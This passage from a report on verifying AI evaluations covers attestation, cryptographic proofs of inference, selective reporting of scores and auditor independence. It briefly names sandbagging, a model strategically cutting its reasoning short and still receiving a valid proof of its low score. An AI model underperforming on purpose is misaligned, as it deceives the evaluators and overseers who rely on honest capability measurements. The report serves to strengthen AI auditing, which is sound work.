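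The pilot also required a good deal of trust in Google. AVERI accepted that some of the company's code was not open to inspection, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. A skeptical auditor would want someone else to do the verifying, though this isn't evidence that Google cheated. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* reports that CAISI, the US testing center, has also signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluations.

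### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The developer then proves, for each answer, that the committed model generated it, and anyone can check the proof.

Proving takes far more computing time than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an existing system, took 388 seconds to prove one use of a 7-billion-parameter model. Newer methods are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time per parameter and token 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's, partly because of faster hardware, though it does not yet hide the weights. At that rate, proving a billion tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model would take one chip six to nine months.

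Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cuts the cost by checking a random sample of the computation. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, *k* random checks catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^*k*

When half the computation is wrong, 20 checks would miss it about once in a million tries. Song uses 153 or more, because a dishonest company could keep retrying until a false proof passed. Proving a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds, and Song has yet to show that this version of the method fully hides the weights. At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. This setting would still catch a company that swaps in a cheaper model, the main fraud Song has in mind.

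### What a certified 30% leaves open

With perfect hardware or a perfect proof, the developer could show that this checkpoint, with these prompts and tools, scored 30% on these tasks, but not that 30% is the best the model can do. If staff used a poor scaffold and a small token budget, the developer would have proved only what the model scored under those conditions. An auditor could see the weakness in the records, but would need to rerun the tasks with better elicitation to show how much it matters.

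The choice of test is just as unprotected. A hash of the 20 tasks proves that nobody changed them, but they could all be routine debugging, which reveals little about whether the model could plan a research project. Song explicitly excludes two other problems that matter for autonomy. One is false information from outside tools, and the other is a model that strategically cuts its own reasoning short, so a sandbagging model would receive a valid proof of its low score.

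Developers can also choose which certified result to publish. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best. A developer testing for a dangerous ability would be tempted to publish the lowest score instead. Suppose a model's true success rate is 35% and the developer repeats the full set of 100 runs five times. The lowest of the five results would average between 29% and 30%, and the hardware would certify it like any other. To prevent this, the developer would have to register each test before running it, and the auditor would have to check that no runs took place elsewhere.

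### Auditors, their pay and their standards

Few people are qualified to do this work. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic occupied a small team for 11 weeks, and an audit under the Illinois law covers much more. AVERI won't fill the gap by itself. Its founder, Brundage, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is not trying to be the auditor, although it plans pilots. But the law applies to only a handful of companies, and it lets auditors contract outside experts, so an accounting firm could bring in AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar teams and an accreditation program. Evaluators would still be scarce, because the people the firms want already work at places like METR and Apollo.

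A second objection is that developers will pay their own auditors. Illinois forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the findings. But a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one the following year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would add waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation, and standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a friendlier auditor. For AAL-3, they would require someone other than the developer to fund the audit. These remedies are sensible, but Illinois has adopted none of them, and it penalizes only developers, not auditors who do poor work.

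Illinois also tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none exist for AI safety, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI is working on some. The lack of standards is most serious when an auditor has to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. A claim like "30% of our research tasks" is easier to audit because the auditor can check it against the company's own description of the test. Even so, auditors will need shared rules on how many runs to sample, when a developer may discard a run, and whether reporting 30% when the records support 24% is a material deviation.
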